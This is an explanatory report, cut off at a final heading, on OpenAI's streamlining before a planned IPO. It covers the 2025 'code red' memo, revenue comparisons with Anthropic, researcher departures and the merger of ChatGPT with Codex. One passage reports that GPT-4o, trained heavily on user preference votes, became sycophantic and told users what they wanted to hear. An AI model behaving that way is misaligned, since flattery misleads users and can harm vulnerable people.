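# OpenAI's streamlining before its planned IPO and the 2026 push to focus on ChatGPT

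## OpenAI's business and its plan to sell shares to the public

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company that Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its best-known product is ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in 2022. In December 2025 OpenAI's leaders began telling staff to drop side projects and concentrate on the core business. Over the following months the company closed its video app, Sora, stopped or merged other projects, and reorganised the teams that work on model safety. At the same time it was preparing an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public.

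It is tempting to read the cuts as preparation for the sale, and for some of them that may be right. But OpenAI was also short of chips and losing ground to a competitor, and either problem would have given its managers a reason to cut even if they had never thought of a stock exchange. Telling these motives apart takes some knowledge of the company's finances, and of four people who made or announced the decisions:

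- Sam Altman, co-founder and chief executive.
- Greg Brockman, co-founder and president. He led the building of data centres in 2025, and by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, he was taking a hand at every level of the company.
- Fidji Simo, Altman's deputy, who ran the applications division until she took medical leave and then, in July 2026, became an adviser.
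- Mark Chen, the chief research officer.

### Where the money comes from

OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, described the company's sources of revenue in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (January 2026). Consumers subscribe to better versions of ChatGPT. Companies buy workplace subscriptions and pay extra as their use grows. Developers pay by volume to run OpenAI's models in their own software through an application programming interface (API). The newest source is the free version of ChatGPT, which earns money from advertising and from purchases that begin in a conversation.

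Most users pay nothing. At the end of March 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million subscribers, or roughly one subscriber for every eighteen users. Its advertising trial had reached $100 million in annualized revenue in under six weeks, but that was less than half a percent of the company's revenue at the time.

Business customers brought in a little over 40% of revenue in March, and OpenAI expected them to match consumers by the end of the year. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026), citing TIME, reports that they did so in July. The Information reported that month that ChatGPT was close to a billion weekly users, a mark OpenAI had hoped to reach by the end of 2025. So by the summer of 2026, the faster-growing half of the business came from customers who wanted help with office work and programming. OpenAI's main product for programmers is Codex,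 a coding agent that writes and runs software with little supervision. Its weekly users had increased fivefold in the three months before the March announcement, to more than 2 million.

### Why compute is the main constraint

Compute means the chips and data-centre time needed to train and run AI models. OpenAI uses one limited supply to train new models, run its researchers' experiments and answer ChatGPT users. A chip generating clips for a video app is unavailable for those tasks, so the way OpenAI allocates compute determines which teams can do their work.

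Friar calls compute "the scarcest resource in AI" and supports this with figures for OpenAI's computing capacity and revenue. The capacity available to OpenAI, measured by the electrical power it draws, grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Over the same period, annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) grew from $2 billion to $6 billion and then to more than $20 billion. That is about $10 billion of annualised revenue per gigawatt each year.

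Friar concludes that more compute would have brought customers and revenue faster. The ratio doesn't prove this, because a company that earns more can also rent more chips, and Friar also says that revenue pays for the next round of compute. To explain the cuts, it is enough that Friar, the finance chief, believed it. At $10 billion per gigawatt, a project that used 1% of the 2025 capacity would cost about $190 million a year in lost sales. This estimate is crude, since the last chip added probably earns less than the average one, but it shows how an experimental product could look expensive even with a small staff.

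OpenAI has also promised to buy much more computing capacity. Fortune's November 2025 profile of Brockman put its commitments at roughly $1.4 trillion for 30 gigawatts, when its reported annual revenue was about $13 billion. By August 2026, the plan reported by eWeek was to spend about $750 billion on compute through 2030. This may not be a reduction, since the later figure covers a fixed period and the earlier one has no stated end date. Friar stresses that the contracts are flexible and that OpenAI commits money in stages as demand appears. She also says that it has to make commitments years ahead, which leaves it exposed if revenue comes in late.

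### The foundation and the company

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the for-profit business, OpenAI Group PBC. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, and the Foundation's safety and security committee can halt the release of a model. The Foundation is meant to protect the company's purpose, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

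This arrangement dates from October 2025. According to Fortune (2025), it lifted long-standing restrictions on raising capital and gave Microsoft, an early investor, a 27% stake worth about $135 billion. The Chronicle of Philanthropy puts the Foundation's stake at 26%, or roughly $130 billion. Both figures predate OpenAI's sale of a large block of new shares in 2026 and imply that the whole company was worth about $500 billion.

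In *Built to benefit everyone*, board chair Bret Taylor presents the stake as a way to pay for philanthropy, because the Foundation has more to give away when the company does well. The Foundation also receives more shares once the company reaches a certain valuation. But if the Foundation stops a release for safety reasons and the company's value falls, the Foundation's own wealth, most of which is on paper, falls too. Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition of nonprofits critical of the restructuring, asked in the Chronicle whether it was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". The committee has the legal power to stop a model, but the ownership figures don't show how freely the Foundation would use that power shortly before a share sale.

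### Revenue, losses and the March 2026 funding round

In August 2026 the Financial Times put OpenAI's annualised revenue at approximately $40 billion, up more than 66% since the end of 2025, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. That implies a starting figure of about $24 billion. Bloomberg had reported on 13 August that annualised revenue was more than $40 billion, roughly double the rate at the end of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026). That implies a start nearer $20 billion, which agrees better with Friar's "$20B+". The Financial Times may have measured from a rate like the one OpenAI gave on 31 March, $2 billion a month or $24 billion a year, but this is a guess.

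The autumn figures conflict more seriously. On 29 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that people familiar with the finances put the revenue rate at almost $70 billion, up more than 70% since the start of July. In December, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's expectations.

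The lower number fits the rest of the evidence better. Brockman told staff that the rate rose more than 20% in July. If it was about $40 billion after that rise, it was about $33 billion at the end of June. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, gives 50% growth between the second and third quarters, which would raise the rate from $33 billion to almost exactly $50 billion. Growth of 70% would raise it to about $57 billion, well short of $70 billion.

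The method of measurement may be part of the problem. According to Landymore, OpenAI adds its income from active subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year, so two people could start from the same month and get different totals. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it does the calculation.

OpenAI spends far more than it earns. Forlini cites a projection by the company, first reported by The Information, that it will spend $45 billion more in cash than it takes in during 2026. A person familiar with the finances told her that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet. That would last almost three years at the 2026 rate, but OpenAI expects the rate to climb. The Paypers reported a projected cash shortfall of $85 billion in 2028, even assuming sales double that year.

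Investors have covered the gap so far. OpenAI announced that it closed a funding round on 31 March 2026 with $122 billion in committed capital, at a valuation of $852 billion including the new money. More than $3 billion came from individuals who invested through banks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) lists Amazon at $50 billion and Nvidia and SoftBank at $30 billion each.

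Amazon made $35 billion of its share conditional on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. This gave OpenAI a direct financial reason to list, but that reason seems to have gone by August. The Chinese financial site that carried 杨's *Anthropic 7月年化营收据称超650亿美元，较去年年底增超7倍* reported in a headline on 1 August that Amazon had completed the full $50 billion. OpenAI had not listed by then, so it must have either met the milestone or agreed new terms with Amazon.

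### The competition with Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and sells mainly to businesses. Press reports in August 2026 put its annualised revenue at either $47 billion or more than $65 billion because they used figures from different dates. Anthropic (2026) announced on 28 May that it had passed $47 billion earlier that month. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) gives the higher figure, for the end of July. CTech's August article compared OpenAI's August revenue with Anthropic's May figure, which made the gap look like $7 billion when it was closer to $25 billion.

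| Date | OpenAI, annualised | Anthropic, annualised |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | over $20 billion (Friar) | about $9 billion (Reuters) |
| March 2026 | about $24 billion, from $2 billion a month (OpenAI) | |
| May 2026 | | over $47 billion (Anthropic) |
| End of July to mid-August 2026 | over $40 billion (PYMNTS) | over $65 billion (Reuters) |
| End of November 2026 | about $50 billion (Forlini) | |

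Bloomberg cautioned that the two companies may calculate the figure differently, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but there is much less doubt about which company is ahead. Anthropic told investors that its second-quarter revenue passed $11.5 billion, according to *Anthropic's quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold* (Stanciuc, 2026). Four quarters at $11.5 billion would make $46 billion, close to the annual rate Anthropic had announced in May. Anthropic also reported an adjusted operating profit for the second quarter, which leaves out certain costs. According to Landymore, OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in one quarter later in the year.

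In about five months, OpenAI went from more than twice its rival's revenue to well below it. Altman conceded to TIME, in remarks that eWeek quotes, that the company had made missteps in product direction and that "we fell behind where we wanted to be" in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model.

### The draft S-1

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, using Form S-1. According to Live Bitcoin News, the form usually covers the company's finances, the risks to its business, its owners and its plans for the money. A company can first submit a confidential draft, which the SEC's staff review without competitors or the press seeing it. The company can then revise the draft or abandon the sale. It must publish the form before it starts marketing the shares.

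OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had submitted a draft S-1, a week after Anthropic announced its own, according to Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026). OpenAI's statement, which Asianet Newsable reproduces, gives the submission date only as "recently". OpenAI said it was announcing the filing because it expected a leak. Earlier press reports had suggested a listing as soon as September, but OpenAI said it had not decided on timing and that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". The draft is therefore stronger evidence that OpenAI wanted the option to list than that it firmly intended to do so. By August, the valuation under discussion was around $1 trillion. In September, Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

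OpenAI also bought $7 billion in shares from current and former staff at the $852 billion valuation, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI年化营收突破400亿美元！潜在IPO前夕再获强劲增长动能* (2026), a Chinese summary of press reports. Outside investors had bought the shares in earlier sales of this kind. The article presents the purchase as groundwork for an IPO, but it could equally have made waiting easier, since employees who have already sold some shares have less reason to press for a listing.

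### What an IPO would expose, and why that might lead to cuts

Anthropic's prospectus, the version of the registration document written for investors, gives an idea of what OpenAI would have to disclose. Mills, citing Reuters, reports that it showed revenue of nearly $4.6 billion for 2025. That was about half the publicly reported annualised rate of about $9 billion at the end of that year. In the prospectus, Anthropic also listed $518 billion in future obligations for cloud services, computing and infrastructure, and warned that the technology could pose an "existential risk" to humanity.

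OpenAI's managers could expect the same treatment, with larger losses to account for. Investors would see the company's total loss alongside Anthropic's, but a registration document does not normally list the cost of each small project, such as a video app or a browser. Stopping projects that earn little reduces the total loss or frees compute for products that sell. It also makes the company easier to describe to people deciding whether to buy its shares. This is an inference from how share sales work. OpenAI has not given the IPO as a reason for closing anything in its published statements about its finances.

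The timing does not show whether OpenAI narrowed its focus to prepare for the IPO. The order to concentrate on ChatGPT came six months before the announcement of the draft S-1, and in January Friar had already named "practical adoption" as the focus for 2026. But companies start preparing for a listing long before they file.

eWeek compared OpenAI's decisions and found that it was supporting fewer separate products while still pursuing custom chips, data centres, consumer devices and humanoid robots. If OpenAI had been cutting only to improve its next set of accounts, it would probably have considered cutting the robots too. A shortage of computing power explains some of the cuts, because it gives OpenAI a reason to drop products that use many chips and earn little. It explains the closure of a video app much better than the reorganisation of the safety teams, because breaking up a small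 team whose work needs few chips frees little computing power.

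## The December 2025 "code red" and the researchers who lost resources

On 1 December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff and called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT. The memo became public through leaks to The Information and the Wall Street Journal. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirmed the main points with its own sources.

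### What the memo ordered

Altman wanted ChatGPT to adapt more to each user, generate better images, and respond faster and more reliably, according to MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025). He did not specify exact fixes. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a 'code red'* adds that he told staff to expect a new reasoning model the following week and said it was already ahead of Google's latest Gemini.

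To make room, OpenAI postponed its advertising plans, according to the Associated Press (2025). It also put off Pulse, which was meant to be a personal assistant, and agents that would help users with shopping and health. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that Altman also wanted to pause side projects, such as the Sora video generator, for eight weeks.

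This is an odd list for a company trying to make its next accounts look good. Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025), in *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race*, describe advertising and shopping as major sources of revenue that OpenAI was counting on to break even by 2030. Altman was postponing new income to protect the income he already had from ChatGPT. That is still commercial pressure, but it came from competitors more directly than from a future share sale. (The advertising delay was short, and the trial was earning money by March.)

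The memo's top priority was to improve the models through "better use of user signals". The longer text of the Journal article, reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), explains how this works. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT shows some users two answers to the same question and asks which they prefer. OpenAI condenses those choices into a signal that trains the model to produce the kind of answer users prefer. Altman's example of success was the top place on LM Arena, a public website that ranks models by similar side-by-side votes.

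OpenAI had already relied heavily on user signals to train GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model from May 2024. Early versions barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, yet did far better than expected on LM Arena. Some staff warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe. In the spring of 2025 OpenAI declared a "code orange", a lesser alarm, over the model's sycophancy, its habit of telling users what they wanted to hear. Families of users who had killed themselves or become delusional sued the company. OpenAI says the causal role of AI in such cases is unsettled, and that it has since changed its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence. When Altman asked for more use of these signals, he was betting that OpenAI could now use them to make ChatGPT more popular without causing the same harm.

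### Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's models

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and it passed OpenAI's models on LM Arena. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 also beat GPT-5 on important benchmarks, according to Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Orders 'Code Red' at OpenAI as Google, Anthropic Narrows Lead*.

ChatGPT was still far ahead in use. Kahn and colleagues cite estimates that its website had 5.8 billion visits in November, compared with 1.35 billion for Gemini's. But Gemini's visits had risen 14% in a month while ChatGPT's had fallen. Google reported 650 million monthly users of the Gemini app, up from 450 million in July, and it could put Gemini into products people already used, such as Gmail and Chrome.

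OpenAI's position was worse among business customers. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic had 40% of that market, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. OpenAI disputed the figures, noting that Menlo invests in Anthropic, but Anthropic's later revenue makes the general picture believable.

Even before Gemini 3, Simo and Friar were arguing inside OpenAI for more resources for ChatGPT, while researchers gave priority to work that might lead to AGI but did less for the ordinary user. An OpenAI spokeswoman denied any conflict between the two aims and said the company planned to spread AGI's benefits through wide adoption. The competition gave Simo and Friar a much stronger case, although the sources don't show whether it changed Altman's mind or only affected when he acted.

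### Lightcap's defence

Brad Lightcap, then the chief operating officer, defended the order at a conference eight days later. He described it as something many businesses do from time to time, called it "a way of forcing company focus", and said that for a company doing "a bazillion things" it was "actually quite refreshing" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says 'code red' will force the company to focus*).

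Google had declared its own code red after ChatGPT appeared, and OpenAI had used earlier code reds to respond to the Chinese developer DeepSeek and to Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI planned to end the December one in late January, after a second large product update. One employee who worked on ChatGPT and coding told Kahn and colleagues that staff had been getting distracted and that the change was good for the ChatGPT team.

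The first releases after the code red were GPT-5.2, in the second week of December, and a new image model, on 16 December. Simo said that GPT-5.2 had been in development for months, so it was only partly a result of the code red. According to the Journal, executives overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the model.

Lightcap's account fits an eight-week emergency well, but it doesn't cover the longer shift that the Financial Times reported two months later, in which some researchers found it hard to get resources at all.

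### How researchers get compute

The Financial Times based its February 2026 investigation on ten current and former employees, most of whom it did not name. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* carries the full text. Its central claim is that OpenAI moved resources from experimental work to the large language models behind ChatGPT. (A large language model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Nearly all of OpenAI's best-known products depend on one.)

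The Financial Times describes the process from the side of the people asking, and OpenAI's research leaders have described it from the other side in podcast interviews. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. A researcher with a project applies to senior executives for computing "credits" and for access to the company's technology.
2. Every one or two months, Chen and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects and rank them. Chen described this in *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), an interview with the Core Memory podcast. The research staff numbered about 500.
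3. They allocate compute according to those priorities. Chen said the hardest decisions were to tell people that OpenAI could not fund a project for now. He also said that researchers were "very creative" in making backroom deals for chips.
4. Pachocki and Chen set aside a large block for the methods they expect to improve most as OpenAI adds computing power. In a spring 2026 interview that Chiang, in *Decomposing OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning*, transcribed, Pachocki admitted that this is not always the most efficient use of the chips. His worry was that many small, interesting projects would otherwise use up the supply.

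By June 2026 the system had become more centralised. In *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), Chen said he was being "a little bit more directive". Each research group now had three to five main bets with large allocations, and its managers had a pool to distribute as they liked.

People who did not work on language models told the Financial Times that in recent months executives had often refused their requests for compute or granted too little to validate the research. The small grants may have done as much damage as the refusals, because some methods show their value only at a large scale. A small trial of such a method may produce a weak result, which then counts against the researcher's next request. One former senior employee said there was some willingness in theory to do other research, but "you always felt like a second-class citizen to the main bets".

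This evidence doesn't show how many requests OpenAI refused, or whether the refusal rate had risen. Any laboratory with 300 projects and a shortage of chips turns people down, and those people are more likely than their colleagues to talk to a reporter. Still, the research leaders' descriptions fit the complaints fairly well. Pachocki says he reserves compute for a few methods, leaving less for others.

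### The Sora and DALL-E teams

People familiar with the teams behind Sora and DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, said team members felt neglected and short of resources because executives considered their work less relevant to ChatGPT. One person added that OpenAI had wound down other projects unrelated to language models over the previous year.

The complaint about Sora matches the memo, which named it as a project to pause, and OpenAI closed the app in 2026. The complaint about DALL-E is harder to reconcile with the record, because Altman listed image generation among the improvements he wanted and OpenAI released a new image model two weeks later.

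Both accounts could be accurate. The team may have lacked resources for most of 2025 and then received help once Google's image generator, Nano Banana, became popular. Or OpenAI may have funded image features inside ChatGPT while neglecting separate image research. In either case, a team's usefulness to ChatGPT seems to have mattered more than whether it worked on text or images.

### Jerry Tworek and the dispute over continual learning

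The Financial Times names three people who left over the change in strategy. Of these departures, Jerry Tworek's has the clearest link to compute. He joined OpenAI in 2019 and led its work on reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years* credits him with a central part in o1 and o3, the first reasoning models OpenAI released. On 5 January 2026 he announced that he was leaving to pursue research of a kind that was "hard to do at OpenAI".

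Tworek wanted to work on continual learning, the ability of a model to keep learning from new data without losing what it learned before. A standard language model learns mostly during training, and its internal settings stay fixed while people use it. People close to Tworek told the Financial Times that he asked for more compute and staff, that the leadership refused, and that the dispute ended in a stand-off with Pachocki.

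The shortage followed from a scientific disagreement. People familiar with the dispute said that Pachocki objected to Tworek's particular approach and thought the existing language-model design was more promising. Techmeme's *OpenAI VP of research Jerry Tworek is leaving* summarises a similar account from WIRED's sources, who said that OpenAI sided with Pachocki over the direction of research.

In the interview that Chiang transcribed, Pachocki said continual learning was "really the thing that we're building", and that he was a little confused by the idea that OpenAI had ignored it. He is pursuing it through in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples and instructions in its prompt while its internal settings stay the same. He expects larger training runs to make models much better at this. Tworek thinks models will remain limited until they learn directly from data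 as they go. He is also interested in replacing the transformer, the design that nearly all current language models use.

If Pachocki is right, OpenAI refused a weaker method for reaching a goal it was already pursuing, whereas Tworek's view implies that it refused the research it most needed. Their disagreement remains unresolved, and the refusal alone is poor evidence that OpenAI had given up on long-term work.

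Tworek himself gave commercial reasons as well. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* describes an interview in which he said that companies must constantly look strong to keep users and justify their spending on chips. But he also blamed rigid organisation and high pay, which makes researchers reluctant to risk their jobs on an unusual idea, and said that all the major AI laboratories were making much the same product. That makes it difficult to attribute his departure to the code red or to OpenAI's IPO plans in particular.

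His own career complicates the story slightly. Chen recalled in June that reasoning models had been an unpopular bet inside OpenAI because the existing methods were working so well. The company backed them anyway, and they became central to its products. OpenAI may have become less willing to take such risks by 2026, or Pachocki may have judged this one to be worse.

### Tom Cunningham and the economic research team

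Cunningham was an economist who had co-authored research on how people use ChatGPT. He left in September 2025, more than two months before the code red, so the memo cannot have caused his departure.

eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, citing WIRED, reports that he had grown frustrated with limits on what the team could publish. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Four people told WIRED that the company had become reluctant to publish work on AI's negative economic effects, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from the team. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*.

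Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, sent staff a memo soon after Cunningham left. According to Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, Kwon wanted OpenAI to "build solutions" and not only publish research on hard subjects. That can be sensible for a company causing some of the problems it studies, but it also gives managers a reason to hold back a paper that describes a problem OpenAI can't yet solve.

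There is no mention of a shortage of compute or staff in any of these accounts. The dispute was editorial, and more chips would not have resolved it. Commercial interest could still have played a part, since a company that sells AI to employers has reason to dislike research on job losses, but the Sora team faced a different pressure.

### Andrea Vallone and users' mental health

Vallone founded OpenAI's model policy research team and spent three years at the company. In her last year she led its work on how models should respond to people who show signs of emotional dependence or mental distress. In January 2026 she joined Anthropic's alignment team, which studies the risks AI models pose, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*.

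Two people familiar with Vallone's exit told the Financial Times that OpenAI had given her the "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. Neither is quoted as saying that executives refused her compute or staff. Vallone did not respond to the newspaper. *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic* (Field, 2026) reported her own statement, in which she described a question with "almost no established precedents". This is evidence that the work was hard, but not that she disagreed with her managers.

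The business made the work harder in at least one documented case. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it said the model was less effusively agreeable than GPT-4o. Many users objected to the colder tone, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In December he asked for more personalisation and more use of user signals, which critics had linked to harm to vulnerable people.

OpenAI kept working on the problem with mental health experts, and in October it reported a 65% reduction in responses that fell short of its guidelines on mental health. But the team trying to limit users' attachment worked at a company that measured success partly by how many people came back each day. That conflict is a plausible reason for the word "impossible", though Vallone has not publicly given it as her reason for leaving.

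### Chen's reply and how to test it

Chen rejected the Financial Times's description. He said long-term research was still central and took up most of OpenAI's compute and investment, and that hundreds of its projects extended beyond any single product. Before the investigation, he had similarly told Core Memory that exploratory research used more compute than training the models OpenAI releases.

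The employees complained about support for research outside language models, while Chen was talking about long-term research, much of which is about language models, such as the work on reasoning. His reply therefore contradicts them less directly than it seems to, since OpenAI could spend most of its compute on exploration and still give a video researcher almost none.

There is also reason to be careful with general assurances from either side. In a Core Memory interview dated the same day as the code red memo, Chen said that catching up with other laboratories on benchmarks was not OpenAI's business, while Altman was telling staff that they should be at the top of LM Arena. Chen may have been describing research and Altman the product. Pachocki later said that research and product had increasingly "decoupled", but both draw on the same supply of chips.

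OpenAI's internal allocation records could settle much of this. The useful figures would be the monthly shares of compute, from early 2025, that went to running products, training models for release, exploratory research on language models, and all other work. If the share for all other work held steady through the winter, the employees were probably describing the ordinary disappointments of a crowded laboratory. If it fell sharply while exploratory work on language models grew, both Chen's statement and the employees' complaint would be true.

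The records would also need to show how much compute each team requested and how much it received. OpenAI's total capacity roughly tripled in 2025, so a team could have received more chips than the year before and still have had too few for experiments at its rivals' scale. A published S-1 would probably not be that detailed. OpenAI could release the breakdown without revealing what any project was about, but Chen gave no figures with his reply.

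## The March 2026 call to drop "side quests" and the merger of ChatGPT with Codex

Altman planned for the December code red to last about eight weeks. In March 2026, after that period had passed, Fidji Simo told all of OpenAI's staff that the company was still trying to do too much. Altman had asked for a better ChatGPT, but Simo wanted better coding tools and more business customers.

### Who asked staff to drop "side quests"

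The Wall Street Journal reported Simo's remarks on 16 March. Peers's *OpenAI, Musk and Focus* places the meeting in the previous week. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelving Side Projects to Focus on Key Business* quotes her remarks from the Journal: "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests." A side quest is an optional task in a role-playing game, and OpenAI's executives used the phrase for projects outside what they considered the core business.

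Simo wanted OpenAI to get productivity right, "particularly productivity on the business front". She called Anthropic's success a "wake-up call". She said OpenAI was acting as if it were in a code red, although she saw little sense in declaring a code for everything.

Altman had a large part in the decisions behind the speech. *OpenAI to cut back on side projects to focus on core business* (Arámburo, 2026) reports that he and Mark Chen were choosing which areas to cut and that staff would hear the results within weeks. A New York Times article, republished in DT Next as *High-wire act*, adds that Altman, Simo and Sarah Friar reviewed the company's projects together to see what was working.

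Press reports differed on who had delivered the March message. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Pivoting to a Focus on Business and Productivity Only* credited it to "Sam Altman and the other leaders", then quoted Simo. In April, a Financial Times article carried by The Irish Times as *OpenAI investors question $852bn valuation as strategy shifts* (2026) said that Altman had declared the code red and Simo had urged staff to drop side quests.

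In August the Financial Times attributed the request to Altman. According to a Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *万亿IPO前夜的OpenAI* (2026), he asked staff to cut back on side projects and concentrate on ChatGPT and on competing with Anthropic for business customers. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) shortened this to a request to focus on the "core ChatGPT business". The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) described "side quests" as Altman's own term.

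Altman may have used the phrase at some point, but none of these reports quotes him using it. The half of the request that the short version leaves out matters more than who made it. Without that half, a reader would think that OpenAI was retreating to its chatbot while it was moving people and chips towards software for businesses.

### What counted as the core business

OpenAI's core business shifted from ChatGPT for ordinary users in December to coding and business customers by March. In mid-May Greg Brockman told staff in a memo seen by Wired that OpenAI would "merge ChatGPT and Codex into one unified agentic experience for all". (Agentic software carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision.) The Next Web's *OpenAI merges ChatGPT and Codex under Greg Brockman* reports that he put ChatGPT, Codex and the developer API into a single product organisation.

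"Focus on ChatGPT" therefore fairly describes the December order. It also fits the period after July, but only in the sense that OpenAI by then offered its chatbot, office agent and coding agent in one ChatGPT app. It fits the spring poorly, because OpenAI was then cutting back what ChatGPT offered consumers. On the day OpenAI announced the end of the Sora app, it also said that ChatGPT would not generate video and would no longer handle purchases, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026).

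Several people close to the company told the Financial Times that Codex might eventually take precedence over ChatGPT. One, who had worked on OpenAI's supply of computing power, said that business software had much higher margins and that moving compute to it from consumers was "trivial". An exasperated early investor asked why OpenAI was talking about enterprise and code when ChatGPT had a billion users and was growing by 50% to 100% a year. This complaint suggests that OpenAI was not concentrating on ChatGPT.

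The leadership changes in May were consistent with the same shift. Thibault Sottiaux, who had built and led Codex, took charge of the core product for consumers, businesses and developers, including ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who had overseen ChatGPT's growth, moved to products for businesses and "critical industries".

Brockman rejected the idea that OpenAI was leaving consumers for businesses. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an April interview with Kantrowitz, he said the company had ranked every possible application, and the top two were a personal assistant that knows its user and an AI that can complete hard tasks. He said OpenAI did not have enough compute for even those two, so everything lower on the list had to wait.

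His denial has some merit, since a personal assistant is a consumer product and OpenAI mostly gave up consumer entertainment and shopping. But the March speech put business productivity ahead of consumers, who had supplied well over half of the company's revenue until then.

The executives also differed, at least in what they said, about what made something a side quest. About two weeks after Simo's speech, OpenAI bought TBPN, a technology talk show, for a price the Financial Times put in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". An executive told the newspaper that the show was not a side quest because it did not drain computing resources. One of OpenAI's investors called the purchase a distraction and said it made no sense to him.

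Simo also told staff that "fragmentation has been slowing us down" and making it harder to reach the quality she wanted, according to Built In's *A Look at OpenAI’s ‘Side Quests’*. Current and former employees described similar problems in 2025 to the Journal. They said that compute moved between teams at short notice and that the strategy was sometimes hard to follow, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas browser* (2026). The Sora team was in the research department even though it was shipping one of the company's best-known products.

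Altman had once described that approach approvingly as "betting on a series of startups" inside OpenAI. Two people told the New York Times that employees had a private chat, jokingly named "Making Sam's Tweets Reality", where they worked out how to build products he had just announced on social media.

### Claude Code's success

Anthropic had taken on far fewer projects. Its coding agent, Claude Code, sold well to programmers and their employers, and a related product, Cowork, does office tasks for people who can't program. The Financial Times put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $30 billion at the end of March, more than triple the figure three months earlier, and attributed the growth to demand for its coding tools. OpenAI's was $25 billion in February. PYMNTS reports that business technology companies lost more than $800 billion in market value in early February because investors feared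 what these tools could replace.

OpenAI disputed the size of Anthropic's lead. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff in April that Anthropic overstated its revenue by roughly $8 billion by counting money it passed on to Amazon and Google for sales made through their clouds. A person close to Anthropic replied that Anthropic is the seller in those transactions, so ordinary accounting includes the full price in its revenue.

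If Dresser was right, Anthropic's March figure was about $22 billion, and OpenAI was still slightly ahead when Simo gave her speech. The dispute mattered less later in the year, because Anthropic's July figure of $65 billion, reduced by the same proportion, would still be about $48 billion, compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI in August. Dresser also conceded that Anthropic's focus on coding had given it "an early wedge" with business customers.

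Brockman told Kantrowitz how OpenAI had fallen behind. He said its models had always done well in programming competitions but had never been trained on the messy code that real companies keep. OpenAI had neglected the "last mile of usability", which meant training models to handle interruptions, odd setups and old software. A team began working seriously on this in mid-2025. By April 2026 Brockman thought OpenAI had caught up, and he said people tended to prefer its tools in direct comparisons, though he gave no figures. In August, Altman was still admitting to mistakes in product direction.

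The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a decision Anthropic was suing the government over. The Journal reported that the designation made some businesses hesitant to work with Anthropic. This opportunity for OpenAI may have been part of the "moment" Simo did not want the company to miss.

### How quickly Codex grew

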